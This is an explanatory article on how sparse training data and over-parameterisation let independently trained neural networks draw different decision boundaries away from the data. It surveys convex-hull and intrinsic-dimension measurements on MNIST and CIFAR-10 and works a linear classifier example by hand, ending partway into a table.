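# How sparse data and over-parameterisation let neural networks draw different decision boundaries away from the data

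## The claim and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns every possible input to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers train it on labelled examples, then score it on a test set of examples from the same source that weren't used in training. Two classifiers can get the same score on the test set and still give different answers for an input unlike anything in it. Suppose two neural networks each tell cats from dogs in 95 of 100 test photographs, and both then receive a photograph of a pizza. Miani (2026) points out in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that a network trained on cats and dogs still returns an answer. The training photographs give no reason to prefer either label, so one network may return "cat" and the other "dog".

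Differences of this kind are measurable. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. The copies differed only in the random choices of training. A single network labelled 94.1% of the test photographs correctly, and that figure barely moved from run to run. To compare the copies' answers the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all copies give the ten classes the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities spread apart. It came to 0.037 on the test photographs, 0.176 on badly corrupted photographs, and 0.277 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. (A larger divergence need not mean a different label, since two networks can both return "frog" with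 different probabilities.)

The usual explanation is that training data occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and large networks have more parameters than the data can determine. Networks that fit the data equally well can therefore have different decision boundaries where there are no data. This is true, but it shows only that networks could differ. Whether they do depends on how training selects one network from the many that fit.

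### Terms

Suppose a machine sorts fruit by weight. Its training examples are plums of 30 to 80 grams and melons of 800 to 2,000 grams, which are enough to illustrate most of the terms. The rule "melon from 400 grams up, plum below" is a classifier. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the class switches, is a single weight, 400 grams. For photographs, the boundary is a surface in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. A decision region is a connected set of inputs that a classifier gives the same class, so this rule has two. A rule that also switches back to "plum" above 5,000 grams has three regions and fits the training examples just as well.

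The support of the data is the region of input space where the data distribution has positive probability, which here is the two ranges of weight. A rule with its boundary at 100 grams and one with its boundary at 700 grams both score perfectly on any test set of such plums and melons, but they classify a 400-gram mango differently.

With images, the support is much thinner than a range of weights. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, use the example of dSprites, a set of drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts on a 64 by 64 pixel grid. Each drawing consists of 4,096 numbers, but once the shape is known, four numbers (size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position) determine the whole picture. The hearts therefore form a four-dimensional surface inside a 4,096-dimensional space. Such a surface is called a data manifold, and inputs away from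 it are called off-manifold. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, restate the general hypothesis in terms of support, saying that the data fall on the manifold with probability one. A surface of lower dimension has no volume in the surrounding space, much as an infinitely thin sheet of paper would take up no room in a box. For natural photographs, the existence of a manifold is an assumption, and researchers usually weaken it to say that the data lie on or near the manifold.

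A model is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than the training data can determine, so that many settings fit the data perfectly. A straight line has two parameters, a slope and a height, so infinitely many lines pass through a single data point. In *Neural Network Approximation*, DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) describe the same situation for networks with more weights than data points, and they consider the central question to be which fit the training method selects. In a small example from Miani, a network with 1,741 parameters was trained on four data points 100 times from independent random starts, and each run produced its own fit to those points. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which a network can just fit every training example.

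The number of parameters in a classifier is only a rough guide to how much it can vary while still fitting the training data. For each label, the output just has to fall on the correct side of a boundary, so the fruit rule can fit its training data perfectly with any setting in an interval, even though it has one parameter and might have thousands of training examples. That freedom comes from the gap in the data. An additional parameter gives the rule a different kind of freedom by letting it place a second boundary at 5,000 grams, where the simpler rule could have none.

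The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs of the same code with different seeds can end at different weights. In the experiments in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), earlier and larger disturbances to training were associated with larger differences between the trained networks' internal representations.

Implicit bias is the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to select some solutions over others that fit equally well. For example, a procedure has an implicit bias if it always puts the cut-off midway between the heaviest plum and the lightest melon, at 440 grams, because neither the data nor the form of the rule requires the midpoint. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, note that when many settings minimise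 the training error, the optimiser and choices such as the initial weights strongly influence the outcome.

Disagreement between two models is the share of a stated set of inputs that they classify differently, so models that differ on 7 of 100 inputs have a disagreement of 7%. It depends on the set, and the same two models can have a low disagreement on test photographs and a high one on noise. Models with equal accuracy can disagree even on the test set. If two classifiers each err on 6% of it, they may err on different images and so differ on as much as 12%. Transfer occurs when an input built to mislead one model also misleads another.

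### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The training data leave most of the input space unconstrained.
2. The model family contains many functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere.
3. Training chooses among those functions partly by things that vary from one network to another, such as the seed or the architecture.
4. No bias that the networks share forces the same choice.

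D is the training set, and F(D) is the set of all functions in the model family that fit it. Steps 1 and 2 together mean that, for most inputs x, F(D) contains functions f and g with f(x) ≠ g(x). Training is a procedure A that takes D and a seed s and returns one member of F(D). Two networks differ at x only if A(D, s) and A(D, t) assign x different classes for some seeds s and t, and the difference is common only if this happens for a good share of seed pairs. The size of F(D) does not determine whether this happens, because A could return the same member every time even if F(D) were enormous.

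The fruit machine can produce both outcomes with the same data and the same family of rules, depending on the training procedure. If training always ends at the midpoint, every run puts the boundary at 440 grams and labels the mango a plum. Disagreement is zero, although infinitely many other cut-offs would also fit the data. If training instead starts from a random cut-off and stops as soon as it makes no mistakes, runs that start at 100 and 700 grams both stay where they started, and they give the mango different labels.

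Real training methods include both kinds. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews how gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, behaves on a linear model with more dimensions than data. The result depends on the loss, the formula that turns errors into a number to reduce. With the logistic loss, common in classification, and classes that a linear boundary can separate, the direction of the weights converges to the one that gives the widest margin around the training points, whatever the starting weights. With the squared loss, common in regression, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting weights, so different starting weights can lead to different fits. The sparsity of the data and the number of parameters can be the same in both settings, so the difference must come from the training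 procedure. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) reports that replacing gradient descent with an adaptive method such as Adam also changes the bias.

Step 4 adds to step 3 because a seed can change the weights a great deal without changing the answers. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. Miani distinguishes such symmetries from the case that matters here, in which two functions agree on the data and differ elsewhere. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 models trained on a problem from number theory had very different weights but agreed, on average, on 99.2% of test predictions. This is good evidence against inferring different functions from different weights, but the comparison used the test set, so it does not show what the models do away from the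 data.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, stated the argument clearly in words. They mainly studied transfer, which they also tested by experiment, but one short passage attributes decision boundaries in general to "Data, Algorithm, and Luck". Luck enters through the random initial weights. Where training data are sparse, they argue, changes to the network's behaviour have little effect on the training error, so the gradient, which the optimiser uses to decide which way to move each weight, is weak. Training is then unlikely to change the initial random values, and these alone determine the layout of the boundary in that part of the input space.

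The word "alone" is open to challenge. A network uses the same weights for every input, so an update that corrects an error on a training image can also shift the boundary in regions far from that image. DeVore and colleagues show that the claim can be made exact for a linear model, where the part of the weights that the data do not constrain keeps its starting value. They add that the reasoning does not carry over directly to neural networks, though it holds approximately for sufficiently wide ones. Katzir and Elovici's passage is therefore best read as describing a mechanism that could operate in any network but whose strength has to be measured.

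Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization*, starts from much the same flexibility but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He considers the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training images. He reports that over-parameterised networks separate the classes perfectly inside the hull, but that their boundaries outside it can take very different shapes depending on how they were trained. He sees this as a source of control, because a suitable training regime can shape the boundary where there are no data. Both lessons can be right. If everyone uses the same regime and it has a strong bias, the networks will resemble one another far from the data, but they may differ there if the regimes differ or if the random seed can still affect the boundary despite the bias.

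Step 1 needs a qualification, because distance from the data does not by itself make an answer undetermined. What the data determine depends on which functions are being considered. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. For a model that had recovered the exact form of the rule, the training data fixed the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries. Ensembles of deep networks, whose confidence comes from combining several networks' predictions, gave confident wrong answers to those same queries. So when networks agree far from the data, their agreement may reflect a shared bias and doesn't necessarily mean that they are right.

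There is no general theory of when step 4 holds. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites work in which agreement between models on shifted data rises in line with their agreement on the original data, across many shifts. It also notes that the earlier studies it reviews give no conditions under which independently trained models will agree. For most networks of practical size, one has to train several and compare them to find out whether step 4 holds.

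### Four meanings of "away from the data"

Researchers use the phrase "away from the data" for at least four kinds of input, and the argument can hold for one kind but not another.

Some inputs differ from the data in directions along which the data never vary. If the top-left pixel is black in every training image, brightening it moves an image in such a direction. The training examples don't show how that pixel should affect the label. The changed image can be extremely close to a training image and look the same to a person. On a curved manifold, the directions that lead off the surface change from point to point. At any one dSprites heart, 4,092 independent directions are at right angles to the surface and four run along it.

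Other inputs lie between training images. Averaging a training photograph of a cat with one of a dog, pixel by pixel, produces something like a double exposure. This image is inside the convex hull of the training data, so in one sense it is surrounded by data, but no camera would normally take it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) states more generally that straight-line blends of two images usually look noisy or implausible, whereas a path along the manifold passes through valid images.

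Noise and heavily corrupted images are further from the training data. Most points in pixel space are meaningless static, so choosing each pixel at random almost never produces a recognisable picture. Networks still assign these inputs to classes, but often there is no correct label, and then the only thing to measure is whether the networks agree with each other.

Finally, there are natural inputs from a shifted distribution, such as photos of cats in snow when the training cats were all indoors, or scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. These may lie on or near the manifold of natural images but outside the support of the training data. They share edges, textures and shapes with the training images, so a bias common to many networks can influence their predictions more here than on static. They also usually have correct labels, so it is possible to check whether networks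 that agree are right.

The cases are ordered from the simplest model to the largest, starting with a linear classifier that can be solved by hand and ending with image classifiers and language models.

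## How much of image space MNIST and CIFAR-10 leave empty

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. If every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. Even if each training image fixed the label of every image that differs from it in 20 pixels or fewer, the training set would fix the labels of only about 10^44 images, or one in 10^192 of the total. CIFAR-10 leaves even more of its image space empty. Its photographs have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per photograph. With only two levels per number, there would be about 10^925 possible images, and the training set has 50,000.

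The count supports step 1 of the argument, but almost all the images it counts look like random noise, which nobody needs to classify. Test images are a stricter check because they come from the same source as the training images. If the training set covers any new inputs well, it should cover these.

### Where the test images lie

The convex hull of two images, the set of their weighted averages, is a line segment, and that of three is usually a triangle. To test whether an image x is in the hull of training images x₁, …, xₙ, one looks for the weights α₁, …, αₙ that

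minimise ‖x − (α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ)‖², subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1.

This is a constrained least-squares problem. If the minimum is zero, x is in the hull. Otherwise the square root of the minimum is the distance from x to the hull. For example, with two-pixel images and a training set of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best weights for the all-white image (1, 1) are 0, ½ and ½. They give the point (½, ½), which is 0.71 from (1, 1), so the white image is outside the hull.

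Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull of its training set. For CIFAR-10, the farthest was about 3,500 from the hull, in straight-line distance with colour values from 0 to 255. That is a long way compared with the distances between pairs of training photographs, which average 4,838 and can be as small as 701. The hull's diameter, the distance between its two farthest points, is 13,621, but it is a poor basis for comparison. Opposite corners of the whole pixel space are only 14,134 apart, and one nearly black and one nearly white photograph are enough to produce a diameter close to that.

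The test images are still much closer to the training data than arbitrary points are. When Yousefzadeh randomly shuffled the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, the test images were still outside the hull, but much farther from it. For one unshuffled test photograph, the nearest point of the hull was a blend of just 26 training photographs.

Test images can fall outside the hull even in the internal features that a trained network computes from pixels. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, all of them were outside it both in a layer with 4,096 numbers and in the last layer before classification, which has 64. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) adds that most test images in a 64-dimensional layer of this kind are relatively close to the hull and far from the decision boundaries, unlike in pixel space. Ambiguous images are far from the hull and close to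 a boundary.

### Why the hull misses them

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, attribute this to dimension. They cite a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the convex hull of the others if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and outside it if N is below that threshold. For 64 dimensions the threshold is about 67 million, so, unsurprisingly, 50,000 training images do not enclose the test images in the ResNet's last layer. For MNIST's 784 pixels the threshold is about 10^115.

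Real images need even more data than the formula suggests. For 30 dimensions, the formula gives only about 1,100 points. Yet when Balestriero and colleagues reduced each CIFAR-10 image to 30 random combinations of its pixels, the convex hull of 50,000 training images contained only 15% of the test images. With 10 combinations, it contained 89%.

A low-dimensional data manifold does not avoid the problem, because the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data. For example, a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane but is a one-dimensional manifold, since one number, the angle, locates any point on it. The convex hull of any finite set of points on the circle is a polygon, and a new point on the circle always lies outside that polygon, however many corners it has.

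Principal component analysis finds and ranks the straight directions along which data vary most, which gives a rough idea of how large a flat space the images need. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 86 in MNIST. They use these figures to motivate theorems about networks trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Real images fit that description only approximately, since CIFAR-10's other 2,974 directions still account for 10% of the variance. Even in 98 dimensions, by the formula for a ball, it would take nearly six trillion images for their convex hull to enclose new points.

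### How many ways the images vary

The dimension of a curved manifold, called its intrinsic dimension, can be much smaller than the number of dimensions of the flat space needed to contain it. Researchers usually estimate it from the distances between neighbouring data points. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it on a line, quadruples the number on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used such a method in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They checked it on artificial dog pictures from a generator with only ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates came out near ten.

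Nearest-neighbour methods tend to underestimate the true dimension when it is high. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 2,000 points sampled from a 20-dimensional sphere, and five returned values between about 15 and 17. On MNIST images of the digit 1, whose true dimension is unknown, the eight estimates ranged from 8 to 85.

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, can also be used to estimate the manifold's dimension. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove that when an image is only slightly corrupted, the correction points towards the manifold. Subtracting the number of independent correction directions from the number of pixels therefore gives the manifold's dimension. Diffusion-based estimates for MNIST are much higher, both in *Hardness of Learning Neural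 Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), which closely follows this method, and in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024), which uses a different estimator. The second paper argues that older methods underestimate the dimension of images, but its estimates depend strongly on the diffusion model's architecture.

Newer measurements haven't settled the matter. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, combined distances between neighbours with the angles between them. Four versions of their estimator gave nearly the same dimension for MNIST digits, but their results for CIFAR-10 photographs differed by up to a factor of two. Variation in contrast seems to explain part of this gap, which narrowed when they evened out the contrast.

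| Source | What it measures | MNIST (784 numbers per image) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 numbers per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melamed and colleagues | Flat directions carrying 90% of variance | 86 | 98 |
| Melamed and colleagues | Flat directions carrying 95% of variance | 153 | 216 |
| Pope and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension, from neighbour distances | 7–13 | 13–26 |
| Huang and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension, from distances and angles | 20 (digit 3), 14–15 (digit 7) | 16–34 (birds), 18–33 (cats) |
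| *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* | Intrinsic dimension, from a diffusion model | 66–120, depending on the digit | – |
| *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* | Intrinsic dimension, from a diffusion model | about 130 | – |

Estimates of the MNIST manifold's dimension differ by more than a factor of ten. The difference matters for working out how much data learning requires, but it matters much less for step 1, because even if the manifold has 130 dimensions, an MNIST digit could leave it in 654 independent directions.

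### Interpolation or extrapolation

Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation as predicting inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as predicting outside it. By that definition, image classifiers practically always extrapolate. Since these classifiers also perform very well, the researchers conclude that whether inputs fall inside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a network will generalise.

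Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the first conclusion. He took networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a few units and reconstructs it. Four to eight units were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in those compressed coordinates nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training set.

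Both results can be true because they use different coordinates. On the circle, a new point is outside the hull in the plane, but its angle is between the angles of its neighbours. Compression can change whether a point is inside the hull, as Balestriero and colleagues show with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner is in the hull of the others, but popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions make many of them look enclosed. So the result for the compressed hull doesn't invalidate the measurements in pixel space or in the 64-dimensional layer.

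With 16 units, only about half the test images were inside the hull, which let Bonnasse-Gahot compare them with the images outside. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor than hull membership of whether a network would classify an image correctly, except with some distance measures in a weak network on CIFAR-10. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a network trained on MNIST and tested on printed digits. The network recognised seven of the ten digits fairly well and the others poorly, and its accuracy was higher where its response to the printed digits was more similar to its response to the training data.

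The data also leave the answer undetermined at new points inside the convex hull. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, points out that infinitely many functions fit a set of data points and differ both between and beyond those points. People choose among these functions by preferring smooth or simple ones. Ord also divides what is usually called extrapolation into two cases. If negative weights are allowed, the weighted averages of the data fill a flat space called the affine hull. He reserves "extrapolation" for points in this space but outside the convex hull, and calls prediction outside both "hyperpolation". Brightening a pixel that is black in every training image takes an image out of the affine hull, because no combination of training images, even with negative weights, can brighten that pixel.

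### Whether pixel space is the right place to look

One objection to all measurements in pixel space is that they have little to do with what a classifier needs. Shifting a cat a few pixels to the left, or changing the wall behind it, can move the photograph a long way in pixel space without changing the animal it shows. Two photographs that are close pixel by pixel may show different animals. If a network responds mainly to ears and whiskers, photographs that are far apart in pixel space may be identical in the features it uses.

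Yousefzadeh concedes that pixel distances aren't always meaningful but argues that pixel space matters because it is the network's domain. It is where people search for inputs that mislead networks, and where some training methods improve a classifier by pushing its boundary away from the training images.

The objection and the reply are both right. Pixel distance from the training images is a poor guide to whether a network will be correct or whether two networks will agree. But the gaps are still part of the domain, so every network must have some boundary in them, whether or not training examples determine where it goes.

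The test images show that empty space alone isn't enough to make networks disagree. They all lie outside the hull, where the training labels alone don't determine the answer. But the best published models in Pope and colleagues' comparison classified 99.84% of MNIST's test images and 99.37% of CIFAR-10's correctly, so two models with those accuracies can disagree on at most 0.32% and 1.26% of the images, respectively. Retrained copies of one network also tend to agree near the data.

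Yousefzadeh's claim that training shapes the boundary outside the hull rests partly on a small experiment. He trained two-layer networks of different sizes on the same two classes of points in a plane. Networks with 2, 5 or 10 hidden units were too small to separate the classes perfectly, and he reports that repeated training could reach the same model each time. At 30 units, the networks could just fit the data, and three training regimes produced slightly different boundaries inside the hull and visibly different ones outside. From 50 to 200 units, the number of separate boundaries grew both inside and outside. He shows pictures of a few networks and does not measure how often they disagree. But the empty space was the same in every run, so the differences must have come from the size of the network and how he trained it.

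## A linear classifier worked by hand

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds the results, giving f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ, where w is the list of weights. It predicts class +1 if f(x) is positive and class −1 if f(x) is negative. With two weights, the decision boundary is a straight line through the origin, and a reader can check every step of training on paper.

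### Why training leaves part of the weights alone

Suppose gradient descent trains the weights on n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the squared loss

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The gradient of this loss is

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each bracket is a single number, the error on one example, so the gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is called the span of the data. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with w − η∇L(w), so it can only move the weights within the span. Now let v be a direction at right angles to every training input, so that v·xᵢ = 0 for each i. Then

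v·(w − η∇L(w)) = v·w − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)(v·xᵢ) = v·w.

The part of the weights that lies along v is the same after the step as before it, and therefore the same at the end of training as at the start. Advani (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calls the set of such directions a frozen subspace. (The first-layer weights of a ReLU network freeze in the same way, because their gradients are also sums of multiples of the inputs.)

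The part of the weights inside the span does change. If a perfect fit exists and the learning rate is small enough, this part converges to the only vector in the span that fits the data. That vector is also the shortest of all the weight vectors that fit, since adding anything at right angles to the span makes it longer without changing any output on the training data. It is known as the minimum-norm solution, w_min. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, accordingly write the trained weights as

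ŵ = P⊥w⁰ + w_min,

where w⁰ is the initial weights and P⊥ removes from a vector everything that lies in the span. The data and their labels determine w_min completely. The seed determines P⊥w⁰.

### Two runs on two examples

The training set has two examples in the plane, (1, 0) labelled +1 and (−1, 0) labelled −1. Both are on the horizontal axis, so they span that axis and the frozen direction is vertical. The loss simplifies to (w₁ − 1)², which does not contain w₂. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step halves the distance between w₁ and 1.

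| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | (0.3, 0.5) | (−0.2, −0.5) |
| After one step | (0.65, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.5) |
| After two steps | (0.825, 0.5) | (0.7, −0.5) |
| End of training | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Output at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Output at (1, 3) | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Both runs fit the training data perfectly, but they put the input (1, 3) in different classes. They disagree wherever |x₂| > 2|x₁|. Doubling an input doubles the output without changing its sign, so an input's class depends only on its direction. The two boundaries cross at an angle of 53.1 degrees, so the runs disagree on 53.1/180, or 29.5%, of the directions in the plane.

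### How the spread grows away from the data

With many seeds instead of two, the same formula gives the spread of the outputs. At an input x, the trained output is w_min·x + (P⊥w⁰)·x. The first term is the same for every seed, and the second equals w⁰·(P⊥x). If the initial weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², then over seeds

Var f(x) = s² ‖P⊥x‖².

This is the initial variance s² multiplied by the squared length of the part of x outside the span. It is zero on the training data and everywhere else in the span, however far from the training points. Neal and colleagues' version has s² = 1/N, where N is the number of weights, and adds a second term for random errors in the labels. That term is zero when every run uses the same training set.

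For (1, 3), the part outside the span is (0, 3). If the initial weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the outputs at (1, 3) average 1, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About a quarter of seeds then give a negative output, so two randomly chosen seeds disagree about this input 38% of the time. They disagree only 4% of the time at (1, 1), but 50% of the time at (1, 30), which is the rate expected by chance.

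An input can leave the span without causing much disagreement, though. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, give the corner pixels of MNIST as a real example of frozen directions, since they are zero in every image. In a linear model with one weight per pixel and an initial variance of 1/784 for each weight, raising one corner pixel from 0 to 1 changes the output by an amount whose standard deviation across random initialisations is only 1/28, or 0.036, small next to training targets of +1 and −1. Raising 50 such pixels gives a standard deviation of 0.25.

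The formula also shows that adding parameters need not increase variation between seeds. With Neal and colleagues' initial weights, the variance does not grow with the number of parameters, and in their experiments with neural networks, the variance fell as the networks became wider.

This spread can be useful. If models agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, their disagreement is a warning that an input is unlike the training data. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, used this idea to design a method that trains a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. For linear regression, they prove that the result has the same distribution as a collection of models trained separately from random starts. These models all fit the training data exactly, and the further an input points away from the span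 of the training inputs, the closer the spread of their predictions comes to what it was before training.

### What removes the difference

The two runs ended with weights (a, b) and (a, −b), where a is the trained part and b the untrained part. Their boundaries cross at an angle of 2 arctan(b/a), so the disagreement depends only on the ratio of b to a. Decreasing b or increasing a reduces it.

If both runs start from (0, 0), b is zero, so both end at the minimum-norm solution (1, 0) and agree everywhere. Small initial weights have nearly the same effect. Dividing the starting weights in the example by ten makes b 0.05 and reduces the disagreement from 29.5% to 3.2%.

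*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) points out that starting from exactly zero fails in a linear network with two layers. The simplest such network outputs uvx, where u is the weight in the first layer and v is the weight in the second. The gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so if both start at zero, neither ever changes.

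Runs that start from zero are also guaranteed to agree only if they use the same optimiser. Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, study a family of optimisers that includes gradient descent. In a linear model, each optimiser in the family converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point, but they measure distance differently. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), labelled +1. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at the weights (0.2, 0.4), while an optimiser in the family that favours zero weights ends very near (0, 0.5). At the input (3, −1), the gradient descent weights give 0.2 and the others give about −0.5, so the two classifiers return different classes even though neither run involved randomness.

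**Weight decay**, a common addition to training, penalises large weights by adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Every step then multiplies the untrained part of the weights by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.25 and λ = 0.01 in the example, w₂ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.041 in 1,000 steps, and the disagreement falls to 2.6%. After that, w₂ halves every 277 steps. The fit is slightly imperfect because the penalty also acts on w₁, which settles at 0.995 instead of 1. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) proved that weight decay suppresses the irrelevant part of the weights in a linear network, and showed how to extend the result to networks with hidden layers.

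Beneventano and colleagues' analysis explains why the corner pixels need weight decay when other irrelevant pixels do not. They study a deep linear network trained on squared loss and assume that the irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated with the relevant ones. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the first-layer weights for an irrelevant input by 1 − ηam, where η is the learning rate, m is the input's mean square over the training set, and a depends on the later layers. If a pixel varies but is unrelated to the label, m is positive, so training can shrink its weights. For a corner pixel, m is zero, so the factor is 1 and the weights keep their initial values. Beneventano and colleagues report that weights on such inputs go to zero if and only if training includes weight decay.

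**Long training on the logistic loss.** For an example with label y, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). Its gradient is again a multiple of the training input, so w₂ stays at 0.5 or −0.5. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) notes that the gradient has this form for a broad range of losses. Training on the squared loss stops at w₁ = 1, where the loss is zero, but the logistic loss is positive for every finite w₁, so training keeps increasing w₁.

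With a learning rate of 1 and the losses of the two examples added together, w₁ reaches 10 after about 11,000 steps. The runs then have weights (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), and they disagree on 3.2% of directions. At (1, 3) their outputs are 11.5 and 8.5. The gap is still 3, as it was under the squared loss, but both outputs are now positive, so the runs agree on the class. Variance between seeds can therefore give a different impression of how much two models differ than disagreement about the class does.

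This remedy is slow. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proves that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ now stands for the weights with the widest margin, here (1, 0), and for almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The frozen part is in the remainder. It becomes negligible only because log t grows without limit, and log t grows very slowly. Halving the disagreement again, from 3.2% to 1.6%, requires w₁ = 20, which takes about 240 million steps. The training loss gives little warning of this, since it falls roughly as 1/t and is already below 0.0001 when w₁ reaches 10.

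The remedy also has no effect on inputs exactly at right angles to the data. At (0, 1) the two runs output 0.5 and −0.5 whatever the value of w₁, so they always disagree there. Wenger and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their distributions over weights, using the closely related exponential loss. Inside the span of the data, the average weights, suitably rescaled, approach the widest-margin solution and the spread disappears, while outside it the initial distribution remains.

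### Counting the solutions

In a larger model, each training example imposes one equation, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, on the parameters. Azizan and colleagues note that with p parameters and n examples, the parameter settings that fit the data perfectly can form a set of dimension p − n. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states a similar theorem for networks with smooth activation functions and the squared loss. If a network has b outputs, each example imposes b equations, and the perfect fits typically form a smooth surface of dimension p − bn, where "typically" means possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. The theorem allows this set to be empty. For example, training a network with ten outputs on MNIST's 60,000 images imposes 600,000 equations. If the network has a million parameters and can fit the data, the perfect fits typically form a set of dimension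 400,000.

The solution set has dimension p − n only if the equations are independent. In the worked example, both training examples impose the same equation, w₁ = 1, so the solutions form a line even though p and n are both 2. For a linear model, the correct dimension is p − r, where r is the dimension of the span of the training inputs. Here r is 1, and more examples on the horizontal axis would not change it, so w₂ would remain unconstrained however many were added.

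The count also assumes that outputs must match the labels exactly. If only the classes have to be right, as with the fruit rule, the solutions here fill the half of the plane where w₁ > 0. No finite weights minimise the logistic loss on these examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the direction that the weights approach as the meaningful object in this case.

### Spare parameters that change nothing

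Many different parameter settings can give the same function. Suppose the rule f(x) = (a + b)x, where x is a single number, is trained on one example, x = 1 with label +1. There are two parameters and one equation, so the solutions form the line a + b = 1. Every point on that line gives the same function, f(x) = x. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays fixed. From (0.3, 0.5) it ends at (0.4, 0.6), and from (−0.2, −0.5) it ends at (0.65, 0.35). The seed therefore affects the final parameters but not the trained rule's output for any x.

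The redundancy in the rule (a + b)x is non-functional, because changing a and b while keeping their sum fixed leaves every output unchanged, whereas the redundancy in w₂ is functional, because changing w₂ changes outputs away from the data. The variance formula covers both cases. For (a + b)x, the untrained direction in parameter space is (1, −1), and an input x enters the rule as the pair (x, x), which has no component in that direction.

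The cases below combine the two kinds of redundancy with different data to show what is needed for trained rules to disagree. Each rule classifies points in the plane and is trained with squared loss from a random initialisation. The basic data are the two examples on the horizontal axis.

| Rule | Training data | Dimension of the set of solutions | Do seeds disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
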